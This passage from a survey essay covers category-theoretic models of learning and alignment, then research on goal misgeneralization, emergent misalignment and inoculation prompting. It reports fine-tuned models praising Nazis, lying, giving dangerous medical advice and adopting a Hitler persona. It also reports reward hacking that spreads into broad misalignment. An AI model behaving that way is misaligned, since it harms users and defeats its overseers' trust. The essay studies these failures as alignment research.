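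Similarly, Ghosal and colleagues prove that deleting the reserved neuron from a two-layer linear network doesn't recover the model that training without the unwanted example would have produced. This is because the reserved neuron contributes to the forward pass, so it affects the error that the other neurons learn from even when the backward pass is masked.

Two later methods therefore change the forward pass as well. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserve some attention heads and neurons in every layer for the unwanted topic and treat three kinds of data differently:

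| Training data | Forward pass | Backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | normal | updates only the reserved weights |
| Labelled as wanted | reserved weights set to 0 | updates only the other weights |
| Unlabelled | normal | updates all weights |

The method is called selective gradient masking. In the linear example, setting m to 0 for the general example would give g = (2, 0) and m = (1.5, 1.5), and deleting m would then do no harm.

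Shilov and colleagues also change the backward pass. The original method, from Cloud and colleagues, masks the gradients passed between layers, which changes the gradients that earlier layers receive. The newer method computes every gradient normally and then discards those for the protected weights. In a lens diagram, this moves the mask from the wire between layers to the wire between the model and the optimiser. A string diagram makes the difference easy to see, although here too the method came before the diagram.

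Shilov and colleagues first tried to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on stories in English and Spanish. When 20% of the Spanish text had no label, the training data included 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. This leakage shrank as model size increased from 8 to 64 million parameters.

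They also took a model trained with perfect labels and checked which weights Spanish text would change if no masks were applied. These were mainly the reserved weights. This supports the absorption hypothesis and suggests that training can maintain a division of labour once masks have created it.

Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. At any given loss on other subjects, its loss on biology was higher than that of models trained without the biology articles. The method needed about 5% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general performance. Undoing the removal took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 13 million for a standard method that removes knowledge after training. These are small models, and a higher loss on biology articles doesn't prove that a model lacks a dangerous skill.

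Ghosal and colleagues' own method, memorization sinks, gives each text an identifier that switches on a fixed selection of the reserved neurons. The remaining neurons learn from every text, so they still benefit from the repeated ones, but they can't rely on any particular reserved neuron being active. With the reserved neurons deleted, the model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model. The separation was only partial, because its loss on the repeated stories rose to roughly 66% of the loss of a model that had never memorised them. In models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, the method closed at least half of the gap between loss on repeated stories and loss on new ones.

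### When separately learned policies compose

Category theorists have a positive result about composing trained parts in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) from rewards. In *Categorical semantics of compositional reinforcement learning* (2022; published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025), Bakirtzis, Savvas and Topcu studied when the best policies for a series of sub-tasks combine into the best policy for the whole task.

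The objects in their category are tasks. Each task is a Markov decision process with a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probabilities of where each action leads, and rewards. An arrow maps the states and actions of one task to those of another in a way that respects the probabilities and rewards. A construction called a pushout glues two tasks together along a part they share. For instance, "fetch the cup" and "carry the cup to the door" share the states in which a robot is holding the cup.

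For tasks glued in sequence, Bakirtzis and colleagues prove that following the best policy for each sub-task is optimal overall under two conditions:

- The sequence is forward-moving. Once the agent has completed a sub-task, no action available in that sub-task can undo it. A designer can always arrange this by removing actions.
- The optimal value function is monotonic. The value function gives the total reward an agent can expect from each state. Roughly, the condition requires that the best action for the current sub-task remain the best when later sub-tasks count too.

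The second condition can easily fail. Suppose a robot at position 0 on a line must fetch a cup and then reach a door at 5, and there are cups at −2 and 3. The policy that fetches a cup in the fewest steps goes to −2, which leaves 7 more steps to the door, or 9 in total. The best policy for the whole task takes the cup at 3 and needs 5 steps. With a single cup, the two policies would take the same route. As with the weights for 6x, the best way to do the first part depends on what comes next.

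The theorem describes a class of tasks for which this dependence disappears, which is the kind of specification that Shiebler and colleagues found challenging. However, it relies heavily on monotonicity, which nearly amounts to assuming that short-sighted choices are best. The theorem also starts from separate policies, so it doesn't imply that a single network trained on the whole task would contain one part for fetching and another for carrying.

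Bakirtzis, Savvas and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated robot arm in *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (2024). They call monotonicity "a strong assumption" but state that their tasks satisfy it. They trained a separate agent for each sub-task, such as reaching for a block or lifting it, and compared these agents with a single agent trained on the sum of the rewards. On block lifting, the separate agents reached a 100% success rate after about 150,000 training steps, while the single agent converged after about 225,000. On stacking one block on another, the separate agents succeeded more than 90% of the time, while the single agent struggled to reach 50%.

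The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of composition. Bakirtzis and colleagues manually designed a smaller set of states and actions for each sub-task. The lifting agent, for example, could only move the hand up and down and operate the gripper, and it observed just three numbers. These restrictions make learning easier whether or not the theorem holds. A single agent with the same restrictions at each stage would have been a better comparison.

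They also reused the first task's reaching and lifting policies in the stacking task. This saved a lot of training, but the final success rate was lower than when they trained all the parts from scratch. The reused policies had learned with only one block on the table, and with two, the robot's hand sometimes got stuck on the other block.

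## Where goals appear in categorical models of learners and agents

The designers of the robot arm wrote a reward for each sub-task, and the theorem about combining policies takes those rewards as given. Category theorists have also built general models of learners and agents, each with a component that acts as a goal. For alignment, it matters whether that component describes what training optimises or what the trained system will pursue.

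### Learners as open games

In game theory, a strategy specifies what a player does in each situation. Strategies form a Nash equilibrium if no player can do better by changing only their own. An open game is a fragment of a game that can connect to other fragments. It consists of

- a set Σ of strategy profiles, each with one strategy per player,
- a play function Σ × X → Y, which takes the state that the players observe and returns the result of their moves,
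- a coplay function Σ × X × R → S, which takes the payoff from later play and returns a payoff for earlier players (their coutility), and
- a best response relation, which pairs each profile with the profiles that the players would switch to.

The best response relation depends on the observed state and on a function k from Y to R. This function gives the payoff for every possible result, including those that don't occur. An equilibrium is a profile that is a best response to itself.

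Hedges (2019) proved in *From open learners to open games* that every learner is also an open game. Parameters become strategies, implementation becomes play, request becomes coplay, and the update rule becomes the best response relation. In state x, the only best response to p is U(p, x, k(I(p, x))), which is the parameter obtained by running the model, looking up the target that k assigns to the output, and updating once. Roughly, each parameter has its own player. The translation is a faithful functor that preserves composition in series and in parallel.

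In the two-layer network with weights 2 and 3, input 1 and target 5, k returns 5 whatever the output is. With a step size of 0.1, the best response to (2, 3) is (1.7, 2.8), the usual gradient step. A player in ordinary game theory who controlled the first weight and knew the second would instead set it to 5/3 immediately, because that makes the output 5.

The equilibria of this game are the pairs of weights that an update leaves unchanged. They include every pair whose product is 5, so the equilibrium condition doesn't distinguish between the perfect fits. They also include (0, 0), where both slopes are zero but the loss is 12.5.

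The learner uses k only at the output it produced, whereas a player in an ordinary game can compare all the alternatives. Hedges suggests that this use of counterfactuals is the only significant difference between elementary machine learning and elementary game theory. He also replaced the comparison with gradient steps in a standard model of two competing firms, and repeated play converged rapidly to the market equilibrium, although this program wasn't formally an instance of the theorem.

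In *Dioptics*, Dalrymple (2019) sought one definition that would cover both learners and open games. A dioptic has three two-way connections, one for inputs, one for outputs, and one for parameters or strategies. In a learner, the third connection brings in parameters and returns updates. In one version of open games, it brings in a strategy profile and returns true or false depending on whether the profile is an equilibrium.

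The main claims about dioptics are conjectures. Counterfactuals are a problem for dioptics too. Classical game theory assumes that players know what each alternative would have led to, but in dioptics they learn this from later players, who might not be truthful. Knowledge about joint choices can't always be split into knowledge about each choice, so the version for games doesn't handle parallel composition properly.

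### Agents, objectives and environments in one diagram

An open game doesn't separate a decision from the agent who makes it. *Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics* (Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues, 2021) separates them with parametrised optics, which are optics with extra connections for parameters. In the paper's diagrams, horizontal wires carry the interaction with the environment, and vertical wires lead to the agents, who choose the parameters and receive feedback.

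For a neural network, the component at the top of the vertical wires is an optimiser such as gradient descent. For a game, it is a selection relation, which specifies the choices an agent accepts. If X is the set of choices, R is the set of outcomes, and k: X → R gives the outcome of each choice, the relation is the set of pairs (x, k) for which the agent accepts x when k gives the outcomes. An agent that maximises a number accepts x if k(x) is at least as large as k(x′) for every alternative x′. Capucci and colleagues describe selection relations as an abstraction of the "personality" or "goals" of agents.

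The main example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. With a separate maximiser for each player, the only solution is for both to defect. If one agent instead makes both moves and maximises the total payoff, the only solution is mutual cooperation, which gives a total of 6, compared with 5 if one player defects and 2 if both do. The two cases differ only in the component at the top of the diagram, since the moves and payoffs in the lower part stay the same.

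Changing the sign of an update can also reverse a goal. A generative adversarial network consists of a generator, which makes images, and a discriminator, which assigns a higher cost to images that look less realistic. Both train on the discriminator's cost for a generated image. Gradient descent on this cost trains the generator to make its images look real, while gradient ascent trains the discriminator to tell them apart from real ones.

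In *Compositional Dynamics in Learning and Mechanics*, Spivak uses a similar device for predators and prey. The two species share one potential, a real-valued function that serves as the loss in learning and as potential energy in mechanics. They respond to it with opposite signs, which produces the standard equations for how the two populations rise and fall. What each component does therefore depends on both the potential and the response the modeller specifies for it.

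Capucci and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that whether a system has agency depends on how someone chooses to model it. In their mathematics, a parametrised arrow is an ordinary arrow with its inputs arranged differently. Drawing a network with an agent on top is a modelling choice, so the diagram can't show whether the network has goals.

### Value iteration as a chain of optics

Value iteration is a method for finding the best policy when the rules of the environment are known. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto (2022), in *Value Iteration is Optic Composition*, showed that one of its two steps is composition of optics. Let f(x, a) be the state that follows when an agent in state x takes action a, and let U(x, a) be the reward. A discount factor β between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. Each policy π then gives an optic:

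- forward: x ↦ f(x, π(x))
- backward: (x, r) ↦ U(x, π(x)) + βr

The forward map takes one step in the environment. The backward map takes the payoff r from all later steps, discounts it and adds the current reward. If V is an estimate of the total payoff from each state, composing the optic with V gives a better estimate of the policy's value:

V′(x) = U(x, π(x)) + βV(f(x, π(x)))

Consider a corridor with positions 0 to 3, where moving into position 0 gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. Let β = 0.9, and let the policy always move left. If V starts at zero everywhere, each composition looks one step further ahead:

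| Optics composed | Value at 1 | Value at 2 | Value at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

But if the policy always moves right, the values stay at zero no matter how many optics we compose. Improving the policy requires the second step, which chooses the action with the highest value of U(x, a) + βV(f(x, a)). At position 1, moving left gives 1 and moving right gives 0, so the new policy moves left there. Alternating the two steps then makes the policy move left at positions 2 and 3 as well.

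*Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics* (Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto, 2024) explains that the second step, choosing a better policy, doesn't arise from an optic in the way the first does. Composition therefore evaluates a policy, but improving it needs an additional operation. The proof that value iteration converges also comes from outside the framework. It relies on a notion of distance between value functions, and in 2022 Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto didn't know whether they could extend this notion to optics in general.

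Their later paper covers reinforcement learning, where the agent has to learn from experience because it doesn't know the rules. Its diagram connects a model, an agent and an environment. The model stores parameters, such as a table Q(s, a) that estimates the total payoff of taking action a in state s. The model's forward map turns the table into a policy for the agent, which acts in the environment. The environment returns a new state and a reward, and the model's backward map uses them to compute an update.

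The diagram makes some differences between algorithms easy to see. Suppose an agent gets no immediate reward and reaches a state where the table gives the two actions values of 10 and 2. Because the agent is exploring, it takes the action valued at 2. With β = 0.9, SARSA uses the action actually taken and moves its estimate for the previous action towards 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Q-learning uses the best action in the table and moves the estimate towards 0.9 × 10 = 9. In the diagram, SARSA connects the model to two copies of the same agent, whereas Q-learning computes the last action with a separate internal policy.

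### The reward and the learned goal

In each of these models, the modeller supplies the goal as a loss, a payoff function, a selection relation, a reward or a potential. In the corridor, moving the reward to position 3 reverses the best policy, but the rule for composing optics stays the same. This generality is useful for describing algorithms, but it means the rule does not single out any goal.

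The reward also doesn't determine what the trained system will do in unfamiliar states. If an agent stores its estimates in a table, its behaviour in a state it never visited during training depends on the table's initial values. If it uses a neural network instead, training on familiar states also changes its estimates for unfamiliar ones. How they change depends on how the network generalizes, which the diagram doesn't describe.

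The background section described an agent that went to the coin's old position. An agent that had learned to follow the coin would have the same training diagram, with the same reward, environment and update rule, and would differ only in its final parameters. These categorical models don't exclude either agent, so by that section's first question, they are restatements when it comes to learned goals.

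### A logic for learners over time

Spivak's *Learners' Languages* gives a way to state properties of the learner itself. It treats a learner as a machine whose state is its parameters. In each state, the machine has a forward function and a request function, and each possible training pair moves it to a new state. Its possible futures form an infinite tree in which every point has one branch for each training pair that could come next.

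A proposition about learners is a set of such trees. If a tree belongs to the set, the tree that remains after any single training step must also belong to it. This suits statements that begin with "whenever", such as "whenever the learner receives a training pair, it makes a gradient step". "The loss will at some point fall below 0.1" isn't a proposition, because it could be true now and false after the next step if the loss were already below 0.1 but about to rise above it for good.

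Suppose a learner multiplies its input by a weight p, with quadratic error and a step size of 0.1. If p is at most 5 and the training pair has input 1 and a target of at most 5, then p is still at most 5 after the update, because the new weight is 0.9p plus 0.1 times the target. So if all the training data have this form and p starts below 5, p will be at most 5 when training ends. This proposition is a very small but usable result about the trained model. Its form comes from the logic, though proving it takes only ordinary arithmetic.

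Simpler guarantees tend to fail because the tree includes every possible training pair. For example, "the output for input 1 never exceeds 5" is false for this learner, because one example with a target of 1,000 would move p from 2 to 101.8. A useful proposition about a model's goals would need to specify how the data restrict each update.

One could try to write "whenever the agent sees a coin, it moves towards it" in this logic. But being able to state the property isn't enough to determine whether training will produce it. Spivak leaves it to future work to develop a richer vocabulary for such statements and to work out how they carry over from one system to another.

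### When a system can be read as having a goal

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, start with a system and ask when someone could consistently describe it as having beliefs and a goal. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which treats a system as a rational agent if doing so improves predictions of its behaviour. They instead require the description to match the system's internal workings.

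The system is a machine that receives inputs, changes its internal state, possibly at random, and produces an output that depends only on that state. The description uses a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which an agent can't see the true state of its environment and has to infer it from sensor readings. An interpretation map assigns a belief to each state of the machine, in the form of probabilities for the hidden states of the POMDP. It has to meet two conditions:

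- When an input arrives, the machine's new state must represent the belief that follows from the old one by Bayes' theorem. (This applies only to inputs that the POMDP treats as possible.)
- In every state, the machine's output must be the best action for its current belief, according to the rewards in the POMDP.

Biehl and Virgo propose calling the machine and the POMDP together an agent. In their worked example, the POMDP has two hidden states, and the machine's internal state is a number m between 0 and 1, representing the probability of hidden state 1. The machine chooses action 1 if m is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. The listed rewards in the two hidden states are 4 and −4 for action 1, and 0 and −3 for action 2.

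These numbers seem to be costs rather than rewards. An agent certain of being in state 1 would get 4 from action 1 and nothing from action 2, yet the machine chooses action 2. Calling the numbers costs corrects the slip without changing how the machine operates, because under the definition the machine never observes the rewards, which exist only in the interpretation.

The definition also excludes very little if we can choose any POMDP. For any deterministic machine with finitely many possible inputs, we can choose a POMDP whose hidden state is a copy of the machine's internal state and in which the machine's inputs arrive at random. We can then set the reward to 1 for the output the machine actually produces in each state and 0 for any other. Both conditions hold, so the machine counts as an agent whose goal is to produce the outputs it already produces.

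Even reasonable interpretations can conflict. We could describe the coin agent as wanting to reach a particular spot, or as wanting the coin and being certain that it is still there. The second description gives the agent a false belief, but Biehl and Virgo require beliefs only to be consistent, not correct. Choosing between the descriptions requires further assumptions about which goals and beliefs are plausible.

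The definition is very strict in another respect, because it requires exact Bayesian updating and so excludes systems that only approximate Bayes' theorem. A neural network trained by gradient descent would be unlikely to meet this standard for a POMDP chosen in advance.

Later work by some of the same researchers does not require looking inside the system. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) interprets only the behaviour that an outside observer can see. Its companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), is about attributing goals and beliefs to stochastic processes. A behaviour-based approach could apply to more systems, but behaviour alone can't distinguish the two descriptions of the coin agent, because both predict the same actions.

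Toby Smithe, a category theorist who works on Bayesian inference, has proposed another account of agents, structured active inference, which he described in a comment on *Category Theorists in AI* (Baez, 2025) as "a fairly neat story about what an 'agent' is". In active inference, an agent predicts what it will observe and acts to make those predictions come true. Its goals are the observations it expects or prefers. The goals are therefore part of the agent's own model, but in the usual version the modeller still chooses the preferences. It would take a separate argument to show that gradient descent gives a network such preferences.

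### The Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the British government research agency ARIA, is the largest effort to apply category theory to AI safety. It doesn't depend on explaining which goals a network has learned. In February 2025, Baez reported that David Dalrymple, who wrote *Dioptics*, was running it.

The programme aims to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific models of the world and mathematical proofs to understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. It is meant to give quantitative safety guarantees like those people expect for nuclear power and passenger aviation. People would write down what they wanted an AI system to do, and the gatekeeper would help check that the system did it.

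Baez listed nine category theory projects funded by the programme. One team, which includes Spivak, is developing a framework for modelling the environment where an autonomous AI system will operate. The framework would let specialists in different fields build the model together and then verify the system's safety. Another team is studying imprecise probability, which can bound the chance of unsafe behaviour when the exact probability is unknown. Matteo Capucci is working on the logic of specification languages. None of the project descriptions mentions gradient descent or the goals that training produces.

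This approach avoids some of the difficulties with learned goals, because a proof that an action is safe doesn't require knowing why the AI system proposed it. But an action can still be harmful despite a correct proof if the world model leaves out one of the action's important effects, or if the specification permits something that people didn't intend.

Baez was glad that Britain was funding the work and thought involving good mathematicians should improve its chances. But he was pessimistic overall because he saw the race to develop AI quickly taking priority over safety.

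Baez discussed the Safeguarded AI programme again a year later, in March 2026, when Moby-Dick (2026) asked in the online discussion *AI Alignment from a Category-Theoretic Point of View* who was using category theory to work on alignment. Baez replied that most people working on both AI safety and category theory were involved in the programme, but that it was "not exactly about 'AI alignment'". He said it aimed to develop systems that let people tell an AI exactly what they want and check that it is doing exactly that. Another participant, Jonty Male, said that people were increasingly using applied category theory in agent foundations, a field that tries to find the right definitions of terms such as "agent" and "concept".

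## Experiments on whether the training objective determines behaviour

In *A Pattern Language for Machine Learning Tasks*, Fan, Laakkonen and colleagues (2024) write training objectives, which they call tasks, as equations between string diagrams. They investigate the idealised view that tasks "determine model behaviour". Experiments can test this view because it is a claim about trained models rather than a law about update rules.

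### Objectives as equations

The loss for an autoencoder averages some measure of the difference between the original data and what the decoder reconstructs from the encoder's code. Fan and colleagues separate the choice of measure from the equation that training tries to satisfy:

dec(enc(x)) = x

An atomic task is a tuple (f, g, 𝒳, p). Here f and g are composites of functions with the same types of input and output, 𝒳 is a distribution of inputs, and p contains the parameters that training may adjust. The aim is for f and g to agree. A task is a set of one or more atomic tasks. To turn it into a loss, an engineer usually chooses a measure of difference Dᵢ and a positive weight αᵢ for each equation, then adds up the averages:

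Σᵢ αᵢ · E[Dᵢ(fᵢ(x), gᵢ(x))], with x drawn from 𝒳ᵢ

Fan and colleagues idealise every network as a universal approximator, which can compute any function of the right type, and assume that training can find a perfect solution when one exists.

Task Φ refines task Ψ if we can satisfy Ψ's equations by composing functions that satisfy Φ's. Suppose an encoder splits a picture of a shape into its colour and a code for everything else, and a decoder reassembles the two. We can then recolour the shape without further training by encoding the picture, replacing the colour and decoding the result, so the splitting task refines the recolouring task. Fan and colleagues prove that the same holds for any attribute that is independent of the rest of the data.

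Such proofs let a designer compare objectives before training a model. But every conclusion assumes that the equations hold, so the proofs rule out only models that a loss of zero already rules out.

### The manipulation task

Fan and colleagues' main example is a task called manipulation, which edits one attribute of the data and should leave the rest alone. It trains two functions. The function get: D → A reads the attribute, and put: D × A → D returns an edited copy with a new value. They have to satisfy four equations:

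- Classify: get(d) = a for each labelled example (d, a)
- PutGet: get(put(d, a)) = a
- GetPut: put(d, get(d)) = d
- Undoability: put(put(d, a), get(d)) = d

Fong and Johnson applied the lens laws PutGet and GetPut to a learner's requests, but here the laws constrain the functions that training produces. Undoability is an extra requirement. If the attribute is colour, for example, restoring the old colour after a change must also restore the old picture.

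The first experiment used 32-by-32-pixel pictures, each containing an ellipse, rectangle or triangle in red, green or blue. The networks had 644,130 parameters in total and trained for 100,000 steps on batches of 512 pictures. They learned to change the shape or the colour while preserving properties such as position and size. They could also produce orange and cyan shapes, although they had seen neither colour in training.

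A third attribute, "blue-circleness", combined shape and colour into one score. Many different pictures share a score, so an edit can destroy information that a later edit needs. Fan and colleagues gave the `put` function eight extra numbers in which it could store that information.

Put turned each of six handwritten MNIST digits into all ten digits while keeping features such as slant and stroke weight. Fan and colleagues picked the six for their contrasting styles, but report similar quality across the dataset. For photographs of faces, they used a model with 1,071,749 parameters and labels that recorded only whether the person was smiling. They restricted put to adding a vector to the picture's code, and scaling this vector produced intermediate smiles, which the labels didn't describe.

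Most of this evidence consists of selected pictures, and the method did less well on text. Fan and colleagues took a model that rewrites Yelp reviews with a different sentiment and trained it further. A classifier found the intended sentiment in 84.1% of the model's outputs after training on the manipulation equations alone, and in 85.7% after more training on the original objective. They report no statistically significant differences. On film reviews, the put function often learned to return the text unchanged. This satisfies GetPut and Undoability and fails only PutGet, which was too weak to move training away from that solution.

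An essay from the CyberCat Institute (2025), a research organisation that works with category theory, draws a broader lesson from the smile experiment. It recommends specifying the desired behaviour as equations and leaving the implementation to gradient descent. It also suggests that interpretability researchers stop examining the insides of networks: "Why bother with the how when you can just declaratively specify the what?" This advice is sound only if the equations specify every important behaviour.

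### What an averaged equation leaves open

The loss for a task averages the difference between f and g over inputs from 𝒳. If that average is zero, f and g agree with probability 1 on an input drawn from 𝒳, but they can differ on any input that 𝒳 does not produce.

In a simple game on a line, the agent is at position p, a coin is at c and the level ends at n. One policy always moves towards c and another towards n. If the coin lies at the end of every training level, c = n and the two policies choose the same action in every training state. They earn the same reward and satisfy the same equations, whatever measure of difference the engineer chose. But if the agent is at 5, the coin at 3 and the end at 10, the first policy moves left and the second moves right.

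Treating networks as universal approximators makes this problem worse, because the network can then represent both policies and every other way of behaving in the new levels. A preference for one of them has to come from the network's design, its starting weights or the implicit bias of training, all of which the idealisation ignores.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran the coin experiment in a video game called CoinRun. They trained agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps. The agent started at the left and had to avoid enemies and obstacles, and its only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always beside the wall at the right end. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, an example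 of goal misgeneralisation (defined in the background section).

Randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of the training levels made the failure much rarer. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level could find coins anywhere in the level. Since no training coin had appeared in the other 80%, the training equation didn't guarantee this success, just as it hadn't guaranteed the earlier failure.

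Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the original agent was heading for the wall or moving right by giving it a wall it could pass through. It kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. The critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, had learned from the same episodes but generalized differently, assigning the highest value to positions just before the wall.

In another experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze was offered a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training reward fitted "go to yellow things" and "go to diagonal lines" equally well, so it doesn't explain why the agent preferred colour to shape.

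The proxy goal doesn't have to match the reward perfectly during training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. They rewarded it for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. When they tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

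### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a language model (training an existing model further) on a narrow task can make it misbehave in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting model also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The usual test consists of eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", with another language model judging the answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the prompts resembled the coding tasks.

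The training equation covered only coding requests. A model that wrote insecure code and answered everything else as before would satisfy it just as well, but gradient descent doesn't seem to favour that solution. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to reach other solutions by varying the learning schedule, but found no strong run with better general alignment at a similar or lower training loss. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) cites Soligo and colleagues, who argue that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to the task.

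Behaviour after fine-tuning also depends on the original model. Zhang and colleagues recorded a model's internal activations on particular questions before fine-tuning, and could predict from them how aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. Fan and colleagues' definition of a task doesn't include what the network had learned before training on that task began.

In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the users' messages to request it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Models trained on this data showed no broad misalignment on the usual test, so the original result depends on the context in which the code is requested.

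In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how training scores its work, led to emergent misalignment. They used a realistic reinforcement learning setup, so the misalignment followed from behaviour the model had learned for reward. Dubiński and colleagues write that later safety training removed the misalignment on chat-like tests, but that up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model worked as an agent.

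More recent work complicates the explanation that a model trained on harmful examples learns to be harmful. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in this field, fine-tuned a model on aesthetic preferences with no malicious content. Of 918 coherent answers, 54 (5.88%) met the paper's criteria for emergent misalignment, a rate similar to some earlier results with malicious data.

The measurements also need care. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect and at first found that a few aligned examples could reverse it almost immediately, but this rapid recovery was largely an artefact of differences in response length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tracked eight kinds of misaligned behaviour across eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment could behave very differently, so a single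 percentage is a poor description of what a model has learned.

### Inoculation prompting

In the control experiment, changing the request changed how the model generalized from the same code. Inoculation prompting uses this effect deliberately. The training examples include an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, and the trainer leaves that instruction out when people use the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the method on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught GPT-4.1 both habits. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before each training example and kept the answers the same, the fine-tuned model answered in English once they removed the instruction, but often still used capitals.

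The method replaces the equation f(x) = y with f(s, x) = y, where s is the added instruction. Every training example includes s, so the new equation does not constrain the model's behaviour without s. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model in general.

A two-weight model illustrates this explanation. Let w₁ + w₂s measure how strongly the model shows the trait, with s = 1 when the instruction is present and s = 0 when it is absent. Before training, w₁ = 0 and w₂ = k, so k is the strength with which the instruction already elicits the trait. Training with s = 1 towards a target of 1 raises both weights equally, by (1 − k)/2 each. The trait's strength without the instruction is then also (1 − k)/2:

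| Training | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| no instruction | 1 | – |
| instruction with k = 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| instruction with k = 0.8 | 0.1 | 1 |

An instruction that elicits the trait more strongly before training therefore suppresses it more afterwards. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in four comparisons, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90, in a separate paper whose main title is also *Inoculation Prompting*. One comparison involved coding solutions that hard-coded the expected test answer. In a fifth comparison, none of the instructions elicited reward hacking from the original model, so the strength of elicitation couldn't predict which instructions would work, though some did.

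The two-weight model overestimates the effect of irrelevant instructions, since it predicts that even one with k = 0 would halve the trait. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, an instruction that mentioned writing code but not the flaws in it failed to prevent emergent misalignment. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced it in models trained on insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular aesthetic preferences. Small changes in wording can also matter. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which the user's answer was always right, which taught it to agree with wrong answers too. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced this agreement with wrong answers, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective.

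The main weakness of inoculation, shown in the table's last column, is that the trait remains at full strength when the instruction returns. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by training on 90 examples whose answers matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless ones. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of answers when a question used the same format as those 90 examples. The researchers then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine of them almost never called themselves Hitler without the instruction, but did so nearly every time with it. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers.

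MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in their reinforcement learning setup, and Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude. Dubiński and colleagues looked for differences that might explain why inoculation works better in that setting. One difference is that reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs. When they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers, the inoculation instruction elicited misaligned answers to the test questions 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. Another difference is that Anthropic's models reason before answering. Including written reasoning in the training data reduced the rate for DeepSeek-V3.1 from 18.4% to 3.1%. Keeping the format but removing the reasoning still reduced it to 6.3%, so part of the improvement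 came from the format.

Two later papers found the same weakness. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the inoculation prompts contained an invented term. Cues such as "quarantine" raised misalignment from 0.21 to as much as 0.51 on familiar kinds of test and from 0.17 to 0.37 on unfamiliar ones. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) examined which prompts bring a suppressed behaviour back in Qwen2.5 models. The best predictor was how closely the model's internal state resembled its state during inoculated training, ahead of similarity in the prompts' wording or meaning. In the two-weight model, a prompt that the network represents as s = 0.5 would bring the trait back to 0.55 when k = 0.8. The Qwen2.5 study covers only two behaviours, though, and doesn't establish that the similarity causes the effect.

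### Adding equations

Fan and colleagues anticipate the objection that a network might satisfy the equations in an unwanted way. They present their view as an idealisation and don't expect a general method for translating ordinary descriptions of behaviour into tasks. They propose looking for loopholes as a lawyer would and adding equations to close them. The CyberCat Institute essay recommends the same approach.

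One of their loopholes is a put that recolours a shape and also turns the picture upside down. If get reads only the colour, and put flips the picture only when the colour changes, all four manipulation equations hold, because undoing the edit flips the picture back. Fan and colleagues therefore add a fifth equation, PutPut:

put(put(d, a), b) = put(d, b)

Going from red to blue to green would now flip the picture twice, but going straight to green would flip it once, so PutPut rules out this function.

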